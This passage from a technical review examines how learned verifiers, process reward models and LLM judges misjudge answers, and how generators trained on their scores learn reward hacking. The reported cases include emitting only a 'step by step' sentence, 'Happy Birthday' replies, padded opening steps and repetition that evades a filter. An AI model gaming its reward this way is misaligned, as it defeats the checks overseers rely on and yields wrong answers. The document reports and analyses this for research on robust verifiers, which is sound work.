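A confidence cut-off would not necessarily catch these cases either. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wore N-95 masks for long periods. The panel judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

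## What do learned verifiers misjudge in ordinary use?

Learned verifiers make mistakes even on answers from generators that were not trained on their scores. The mistakes described here therefore affect anyone who uses a verifier to choose between samples. Training a generator on a verifier's scores exposes further weaknesses.

### Coherence mistaken for correctness

A verifier should compare a solution with the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether verifiers do this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. In some tests, they left the candidate solutions unchanged but removed the question, swapped it for a different one, or changed its numbers. In others, they kept the question and cut some or all of the reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems when the verifier picked the best of 8 or 16 candidates.

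| Generator and verifier | Single answer | Original question | No question | Wrong question | Second half of steps cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 7B PRM | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.5B PRM | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 8B ORM | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 8B PRM | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

Verifiers that weren't shown the question kept between 71 and 93 per cent of their gain over a single answer. They could do so because a correct solution is usually internally consistent, while a mistake often leaves numbers that don't match or a step that doesn't follow. Consistency is therefore a good clue to correctness, but it fails when a generator misreads the problem and then solves the wrong one correctly.

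The paper's title overstates the result, however. With the wrong question, the Llama verifiers did slightly worse than a single answer, so they evidently check whether the question and solution match. Changing the numbers in the question also changed one PRM's scores a lot, especially on GSM8K. Removing the question does not hide it completely if the solution restates it. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often verifiers accept a good solution to a misread problem. They suggest, but did not try, training verifiers on altered problems to teach them when a change to the question should change the answer.

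Some judges even accept answers with no content.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A candidate can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways this happens. A model may find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. It may make an unproven assumption that turns out to be true, or use an invalid method that happens to give the right number. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after steps that do not lead to it.

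Some models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 26 per cent of a base model's correct responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8 per cent of the model's correct responses after reinforcement learning, or 6 per cent when the training also used process rewards.

A 72-billion-parameter ORM selected more correct answers when it had more candidates to choose from, but some of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* by having people check the reasoning in the selected answers. In one solution, the model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still gave the right final answer.

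The flaws were more common on harder problems. They were also more common in Llama-3.1-70B's answers than in those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made more logical errors. Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length, so the rates may differ for current generators.

Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning also inflate pass@N. When Wang and colleagues counted only sound solutions, the gap between pass@N and best-of-N shrank. So part of the generation-verification gap comes from answers that a careful checker of reasoning should reject.

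Answer keys and rollouts both tend to give such solutions good labels, so verifiers trained on those labels learn to accept them.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tests PRMs on 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the error in 3.8 per cent of them, averaged over four sets of problems. The same base model reached 38.2 per cent when trained on human labels and 53.9 per cent when trained on rollout labels that an LLM judge had confirmed. The 72-billion-parameter version reached only 58.1 per cent.

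Best-of-N tests can hide this weakness because they check only the final answer. In the Qwen team's experiments, a PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels averaged 65.9 per cent at choosing among eight candidates, compared with 64.9 per cent for a PRM trained on human labels, even though the human-label PRM was much better at finding errors. A PRM that rejects a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning may lose a point, so developers who tune only for best-of-N can favour more tolerant PRMs. The PRM trained on confirmed labels did well on both measures, scoring 67.6 per cent in the best-of-N test.

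### Answers from newer generators

Developers train a judge on answers from the generators available at the time, but users may apply it to answers from newer ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two groups of generators. The weaker, mostly older group solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of olympiad-style problems in one attempt, and the stronger group solved 42 to 50 per cent. The judges had to pick the correct one of two answers from the same generator.

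All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The nine judges came from three base models, each trained in three ways. The table shows the results for direct preference optimisation, which trains a judge on pairs of good and bad judgements.

| Judge | Change in accuracy on stronger generators' answers | Gain from training on those answers instead | Gain remaining if the old judge trains further on them |
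|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

The first column mixes two effects, because a strong generator's wrong answers may be harder to spot no matter what the judge was trained on. The second column is better evidence that the old training data was the problem. Under ordinary fine-tuning, new data helped by only 0.3 to 2.0 points, so old data explains less of the drop there. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old judge on new answers worked almost as well as training from scratch. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers also remained fairly accurate on the weaker group's.

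Judges often lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new generators. Singh and colleagues tested judges on fresh answers to both training questions and unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A judge may partly remember which answers to its training questions were right, so a test that reuses those questions will overstate its accuracy.

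### Reasoning that corrects itself

Newer reasoning models first produce a long "thinking" text, in which they try ideas, abandon some and correct mistakes, and then write a tidy solution. Most PRMs were trained only on tidy solutions, so they may mark down useful detours and corrected mistakes.

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly in *ReasonFlux-PRM*. They had several PRMs score 59,000 long reasoning texts. For each PRM, they fine-tuned a separate copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 texts that PRM scored highest, then measured how well the resulting models solved problems.

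| Chooser of the training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 13.3 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen team's PRM, 72B | 33.3 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same PRM, reading only the tidy solution | 36.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| People | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7B | 40.0 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

The Math-Shepherd PRM did slightly worse than random choice, but the 72-billion-parameter PRM did far better, so a PRM trained on tidy solutions can still be useful on long reasoning. Hiding the thinking text from the larger PRM improved its choices only a little, with a difference of one problem on the AIME. The unfamiliar format therefore seems to explain only a small part of its disadvantage.

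Zou and colleagues trained ReasonFlux-PRM on 10,000 examples that included the thinking text. Each step's target score combined its similarity to the final solution, its similarity to the previous step, and GPT-4o's rating of its logic. They also scored the whole text by how often another model solved the problem when following the same general strategy.

ReasonFlux-PRM also beat the older PRMs and a majority vote in best-of-N tests. But the generator in those tests came from the fine-tuning experiment and was apparently the version trained on data selected by ReasonFlux-PRM, which may have given ReasonFlux-PRM an advantage. Rewarding similarity to the final solution is also risky, because a step can resemble a wrong solution as closely as a right one.

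An easier remedy is to have the verifier read only the final write-up. Li and Zhu's hidden-state verifier worked much better this way than when it read everything, but a verifier that skips the thinking text cannot find errors that appear only there.

### Scores that are too high

A verifier can rank candidates well and still give them misleading scores. If a PRM's score is supposed to be the chance of success, then the generator should go on to solve the problem from 80 per cent of the partial solutions that score 0.8. Such scores are *calibrated*. The usual measure of how far scores fall short of this sorts them into groups and averages the gaps:

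$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average score}_b - \text{success rate}_b\big|$$

where n_b is the number of scores in group b and n is the total.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that PRMs usually overestimated the chance of a correct answer, especially with weak generators and hard problems. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM had a calibration error of 0.51 when a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted AIME problems.

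A PRM's score can differ from the true chance of success partly because the PRM has no information about which generator will finish the solution. The hard labels used in training also contribute, because they mark a step as correct if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. A PRM that had learned these labels perfectly would give a score of 0.57 where the true chance of success is 10 per cent. The Qwen team also meant its scores to measure whether a step is correct, so part of the error comes from reading them as a chance of success.

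The difference matters when a system uses the score to decide how many candidates to draw. If each candidate succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one correct answer is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. Suppose the PRM gives a score of 0.8 when the true chance is 0.1. For a 99 per cent chance of success, the formula asks for 3 candidates at p = 0.8 and 44 at p = 0.1. A system that trusts the PRM will draw 3, which contain a correct answer only 27 per cent of the time.

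Park and colleagues recalibrated the PRM using rollouts on 500 MATH training questions. They replaced its output layer with one that gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of the chance of success. For the low estimate, the training loss penalises overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates. Recalibration cut the error on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07, but on MATH only from 0.11 to 0.09. Simply lowering every score would achieve some of the AIME improvement, because success there is so rare.

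They then used the low estimate to set the number of candidates, up to 64, and the original PRM to choose among them. The average number of candidates is in brackets.

| Generator and test | One candidate | Best of 64 | Number set by original scores | Number set by calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 (1) | 46.2 (41) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 (1) | 83.7 (15) |
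| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1 | 26.7 | 14.3 (1) | 18.0 (62) |

The original scores were so high that the system nearly always stopped after one candidate. With calibrated scores, it used about a quarter of the 64-candidate maximum for the stronger generator on MATH and scored 1.7 points below best-of-64. On the AIME, it used almost all 64 candidates and scored well below best-of-64, though much of that difference may be chance because there were only 60 problems.

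Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate, so calibrating the scores without changing their order doesn't affect its choice. It can change the result of a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer. If one candidate for answer X scores 0.9 and two for answer Y score 0.5 each, Y wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If calibration lowers these scores to 0.6 and 0.2, the order is the same but X wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

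### Order, length and familiar style

Features unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first, can sway judges that compare answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 general models as judges and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They measured the effect of order by showing each judge pairs of chatbot responses in both orders. A judge with no overall preference for a position should choose each position half the time.

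As a judge, Qwen3-8B chose the response in one position about 69 per cent of the time. A judge that prefers the same response in both orders chooses each position once, so, ignoring ties, Qwen3-8B must have chosen the same position in both orders on at least 38 per cent of pairs. Its verdicts hardly changed when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it agreed with the labels only 64.5 per cent of the time. Asking the same judge again is therefore a poor test of whether it is right, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable.

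Larger models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 departed from an even split by 8.3 points and GPT-5.4-mini by 1.3. A judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others may still come out even overall, so it also helps to count how often swapping the answers changes the verdict. The median rate was 9 per cent on the chatbot pairs and 17 per cent on the harder JudgeBench pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7 to 25.3 per cent.

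Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing judges the answers in both orders and combining the verdicts raised their consistency from about 60 to 85 per cent. But a judge can still prefer the same wrong answer in both orders.

Length had almost no effect on the verdicts in Norman and colleagues' study, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But the study used only one set of instructions, and none of the judges was a small model specially trained for judging. Such models did very badly in Huang and colleagues' earlier test, where the wrong answer was often longer or more polished.

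Percentage agreement also makes judges look more reliable than they are, according to the paper. On the chatbot pairs, about 85 per cent agreement with people corresponded to a κ of only about 0.5. The paper's explanation is that judges and people would agree by chance about one time in three, but that rate would give a κ of 0.78. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, and κ apparently includes them, so disagreement about ties may account for much of the gap.

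Judges may also prefer their own style of writing. Norman and colleagues did not measure this, but they cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models recognise and favour their own outputs. This preference matters most when the candidates come from several models and one of those models is the judge or closely related to it. Using a judge from a different model family is an obvious precaution, though that judge may still favour a candidate written in a style like its own.

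## What happens when a model is trained to please a learned verifier?

Developers also use a learned verifier's scores as the reward when they train a generator by reinforcement learning. If the verifier overrates some kind of bad answer, the generator can learn to write more answers of that kind, which raises the score without improving the quality it should measure. This is called *reward hacking*.

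### Why training is harsher than selection

Best-of-N can only choose from what the generator already writes, so a verifier's error does little harm if the answers that trigger it are rare. Training removes this protection, because it changes how often the generator writes them. Most training methods reward the generator for its average score and penalise it for moving away from the original model. The generator that does best under this rule writes an answer y with probability

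$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\,\text{score}(y)/\beta}$$

where β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the verifier gives correct answers 0.8 and ordinary wrong answers 0.3, but gives 1.0 to one strange kind of wrong answer that the generator writes once in 10,000 attempts:

| Generator | Correct (%) | Ordinary wrong (%) | Strange wrong (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
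| Before training | 30.0 | 69.99 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.1 | 98.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.02 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 0.98 |

Training works as intended with the larger penalty. The smaller penalty raises the average score further, but accuracy falls below its level before training. Best-of-16 with the original generator would have sampled the strange answer on only about one problem in 600. Several of the training runs described below set β at 0.001, although real training usually stops well short of the mathematical optimum.

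### High rewards and almost no correct answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how easily this happens with three public PRMs. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that estimate the chance of success, so a solution's score was that of its last step. The third was the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which looks for wrong steps, so a solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step.

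They first had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured how the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed. Four kinds of edit altered only the style, and four altered the logic or the question:

| Edit | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
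| Swapping in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style barely affected either PRM's scores. The results for swapped questions are less clear because the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent. The main text reports that swapping the question typically lowered the Skywork PRM's score by about 0.8 and mostly did not affect the Qwen PRM's. But the averages above, which come from the appendix, show a larger drop for the Qwen PRM. The appendix also lists identical figures for the Skywork PRM with a swapped question and with a missing one, so one pair may be a copying error.

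Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training updates and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline result of rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent fits the Qwen run better than the Skywork run.

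The two generators hacked their PRMs in different ways. The one trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate but faulty mathematics. To see how much the wording mattered, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 per cent of the gain. They attribute the remaining gain to content, but accuracy had hardly improved, so the remaining gain is not evidence of better reasoning.

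The generator trained with the Qwen PRM learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the response's lowest step score is high.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that searching for text that raises scores worked well against the smallest PRM but had little effect on the other two.

### Do PRMs only detect fluency?

The Qwen PRM lowered its score sharply when Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in the question or added an unsupported assumption to the solution, although the writing was as fluent as before. This is evidence against their broad conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. The one-sentence hack doesn't show a preference for fluency either, because a PRM that checks for wrong steps should also accept a sentence with no mistake in it. The fault is in rewarding a solution that never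 reaches an answer, and a simple rule requiring an answer would have blocked this hack.

The Skywork run fits the claim better, but it used only the smallest PRM and one small generator. That generator could solve almost none of the AIME problems, so the PRM had few correct solutions to reward. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write programs for graphics processors, reports that reward hacking typically appears when tasks are too hard for the model. The hacked answers may then be the only ones that earn a reward. Stronger generators trained on easier problems have done better, at least for a while.

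### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead, a rule already common for ranking candidates. If w is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step t is

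$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Consider a solution that starts with two harmless remarks and then goes wrong, scored by a PRM that gives wrong steps negative scores:

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Minimum-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Announces a plan | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Makes a wrong calculation | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
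| Draws a wrong conclusion | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Summed credit encourages the generator to restate the problem, even though the solution fails. It also rewards padding. Three more opening remarks scoring 0.9 each would raise the total from 0.6 to 3.3 but leave the minimum at −0.6. In one example from Cheng and colleagues' training data, summed credit was positive for all three steps of preliminary thinking and negative for all six steps of the solution. Training on such credit taught the generator to think about problems without solving them.

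Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 generators on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed credit, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics generator on five tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30. With minimum-based credit and no answer key, the same generator averaged 49.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 when the answer key supplied the reward. It also needed about 30 per cent as many updates as answer-key training to reach the same accuracy on MATH.

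Minimum-based credit delayed hacking but did not prevent it. After 270 updates, the generator began to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The PRM scored these highly because it processes text from left to right and has no information about whether a solution will follow. Another version compared responses in a way that penalised those with more steps, so the generator learned to put its whole response into one very long step.

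Adding answer-key rewards for 10 per cent of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that improvement came from one test, the AMC, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four tests, the average was 46.0 with mixed rewards, 45.4 with the PRM alone and 45.3 with the answer key alone. All these scores come from the best version saved during training, and a developer would need labelled test questions to identify that version.

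Checking answers against a key can also let bad solutions through. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a mixed-reward run, the generator began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still marked correct. Training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving no reward to solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, but the generator learned forms of repetition that the program missed.

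### A second test of minimum-based credit

Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the PURE experiment with two PRMs of their own, running each setting three times. All three generators learned to exploit the PRM trained on human labels, even with answer-key rewards for 10 per cent of the problems. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics generator did so in fewer than 50 updates.

The unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit. Both mathematics generators trained with it for 532 updates and showed no sign of hacking, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one ended about 4 points more accurate than a copy trained on the answer key. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B began hacking the unsupervised PRM after about 100 updates, but it began hacking the PRM trained on human labels after about 30. Against the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped, much like the generator in *Reward Under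 Attack*, and the PRM scored one of these fragments 0.99.

To explain the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM by ordinary fine-tuning, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. Empty answers no longer earned high scores, though the generator still hacked the new PRM by writing its whole solution as a single step. The kind of hack therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on how the PRM learns from them.

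Gadetsky and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment exactly. They used larger PRMs, and they doubled the original learning rate in their PRM-only runs, which may have made hacking start earlier. But their mixed-reward runs used the original rate, so faster learning doesn't explain why those failed too.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried PRMs early in its work on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, and then dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the PRM takes extra work. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, it used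 only fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

DeepSeek used a learned model to reward helpfulness in R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking there too. The reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. DeepSeek had trained the reward model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens but didn't limit the length of the answers it scored, and this may have contributed to the hacking. The reward model scored whole answers, so this case is evidence about learned rewards in general, not about scoring individual steps.

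"Inevitably" is stronger than the later evidence supports, since two generators completed training on the unsupervised PRM's scores without visible hacking. But those runs were short, and the same PRM failed with a third generator.

### Updating and checking the verifier

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues (2025), retrains the PRM while training the generator. It uses an implicit PRM, which needs only outcome labels. PRIME checks the generator's latest solutions against an answer key and uses the results to update both models. If the generator starts to write wrong answers that the PRM overrates, these updates should lower their scores. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits this kind of online updating with reducing reward hacking.

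In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9 per cent, compared with 53.3 for PURE with mixed rewards. When the AMC scores are excluded, PRIME averages 46.7 per cent and PURE 46.0. PRIME cannot replace an answer key, because it relies on one throughout.

DeepSeek returned to learned verifiers in DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a model that writes mathematical proofs. Proofs have no answer key, so a verifier lists the faults in each proof and grades it. A verifier rewarded only for matching experts' grades could reach the right grade by inventing faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade, and made this check part of the verifier's reward. It then used the verifier to reward the proof generator during training. Checking the listed faults discourages false criticism, but it does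 less to stop the verifier from overlooking faults, the more common error among the proof judges described earlier.

### Step scores that helped agents

An agent may take 50 actions before it learns whether it has succeeded. GRPO gives all of them the same credit, and no credit at all when every attempt at the task fails. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, fill this gap with Jev, the decision model that earlier sections describe as a judge. Jev reads the log of an attempt, including whether it succeeded, and gives the probability p that each action made progress. Their method, DM-PRM, turns this into a credit

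$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all attempts at the task. It then adds the credit, multiplied by a fixed weight, to GRPO's usual credit for the outcome. If μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.2, an action with p = 0.7 earns 2 and one with p = 0.1 earns −1. Because the formula compares each action with the average, a longer attempt does not automatically earn more.

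After 150 training updates on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time with GRPO alone and 90.0 per cent with DM-PRM. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success rose from 59.1 to 72.2 per cent. The gains were only 2 to 7 points when Fan and colleagues added DM-PRM to two methods that already credited individual steps.

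The quality of the step scores mattered. Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a rule that rewarded any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier action. The agent learned to keep looking around and checking what it was carrying. After 60 updates it succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.1 per cent for plain GRPO and 72.1 per cent for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run.

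An agent can learn the wrong behavior even when the verifier's scores are reasonable. An untrained agent on WebShop usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored below average and searching scored above average. The agent therefore learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another.

ProVer, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), uses a judge to choose which turns to test, but not to set the reward. The judge compares successful and failed attempts and picks up to four consecutive turns that may explain a success. The software then restores the situation before and after those turns and runs eight new attempts from each point. If two of eight succeed from the earlier point and six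 of eight from the later one, the chosen turns receive an extra credit of 0.5. The generator gains little by producing turns the judge favors, because the extra credit depends on actual successes.

| Method | Average with 2B generator (%) | Average with 4B generator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Credit taken directly from the judge's verdicts | 54.3 | 62.3 |
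| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The averages cover ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of questions that require searching for information. ProVer used GPT-5.4-mini as its judge, but with the larger generator, a 9-billion-parameter judge did about as well (62.8) as the full GPT-5.4 (62.4). Choosing turns at random gave 59.7.

Eight attempts give only a noisy estimate of the chance of success. If that chance is 50 per cent both before and after the chosen turns, the turns will still receive positive credit 40 per cent of the time by luck. ProVer ignores negative results, so these errors do not cancel out. It also requires an environment that the software can reset to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated house but often impossible on the live web.

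### Editing a reward model's final layer

Another approach is to remove known weaknesses from the reward model. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one designed to fool a reward model. The flaws fall into 13 types, including false authority, flattery and missing caveats. Most of the questions concern law, policy or compliance, and for these the flawed answers are about as long as the good ones, so length is little help in telling them apart.

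Liu and colleagues tested eight ORMs with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The models chose the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, but each had at least one serious weakness. One 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly in only 21.4 per cent of pairs where the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. The 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9 per cent and a 3-billion-parameter one averaged 82.8 per cent, so larger models were not reliably more accurate.

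Their repair, HARVE, changes only the scoring head, which multiplies the model's internal representation h of an answer by a list of weights w. Liu and colleagues find the directions in which h shifts when a flawed answer fools the model, and reduce the weights along them:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

P picks out the part of w that lies along those directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose w is (2, 1), and flawed answers differ from good ones mainly in having a high second number. A good answer at (1, 0) scores 2.0 and a flawed one at (0.8, 0.9) scores 2.5. With α at 1, the edit removes the second weight, so the good answer still scores 2.0 but the flawed one drops to 1.6.

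The edit needs a few example pairs but no further training. According to the results table, the eight models' average accuracy rose from 62 to 86 per cent on the types of flaw that Liu and colleagues targeted. The better of two fine-tuned alternatives averaged about 70 per cent. On the other types, average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, although three models got slightly worse.

### What has been tried in training?

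A fixed test such as HARVE's benchmark measures resistance to known tricks, while a generator in training keeps looking for new ones. The remedies have had very different amounts of testing under that pressure:

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-based credit | Up to 1,000 updates | Delayed hacking |
| Answer key for 10% of problems | Up to 1,000 updates | Stable in the original main runs, failed in the repeat |
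| Unsupervised PRM | 532 updates | No hacking by two of three generators |
| DM-PRM, with outcome rewards | 150 updates | Higher success in two environments |
| ProVer, with outcome rewards | 100 updates | Higher average success in three environments |
| HARVE | Fixed pairs of answers | Fewer known errors |

PRIME and DeepSeekMath-V2 also used their verifiers in full training runs. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the check on the verifier's criticisms was one of several changes, so its effect on reward hacking is hard to isolate.

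These experiments leave other proposals untested. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs that have different weaknesses and training them on deliberately corrupted solutions. Cheng and colleagues suggest PRMs that reason in writing, which might detect an empty answer or endless repetition. Even the longest test in the table is short by the standards of large developers. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, describes training that can run for thousands of updates.
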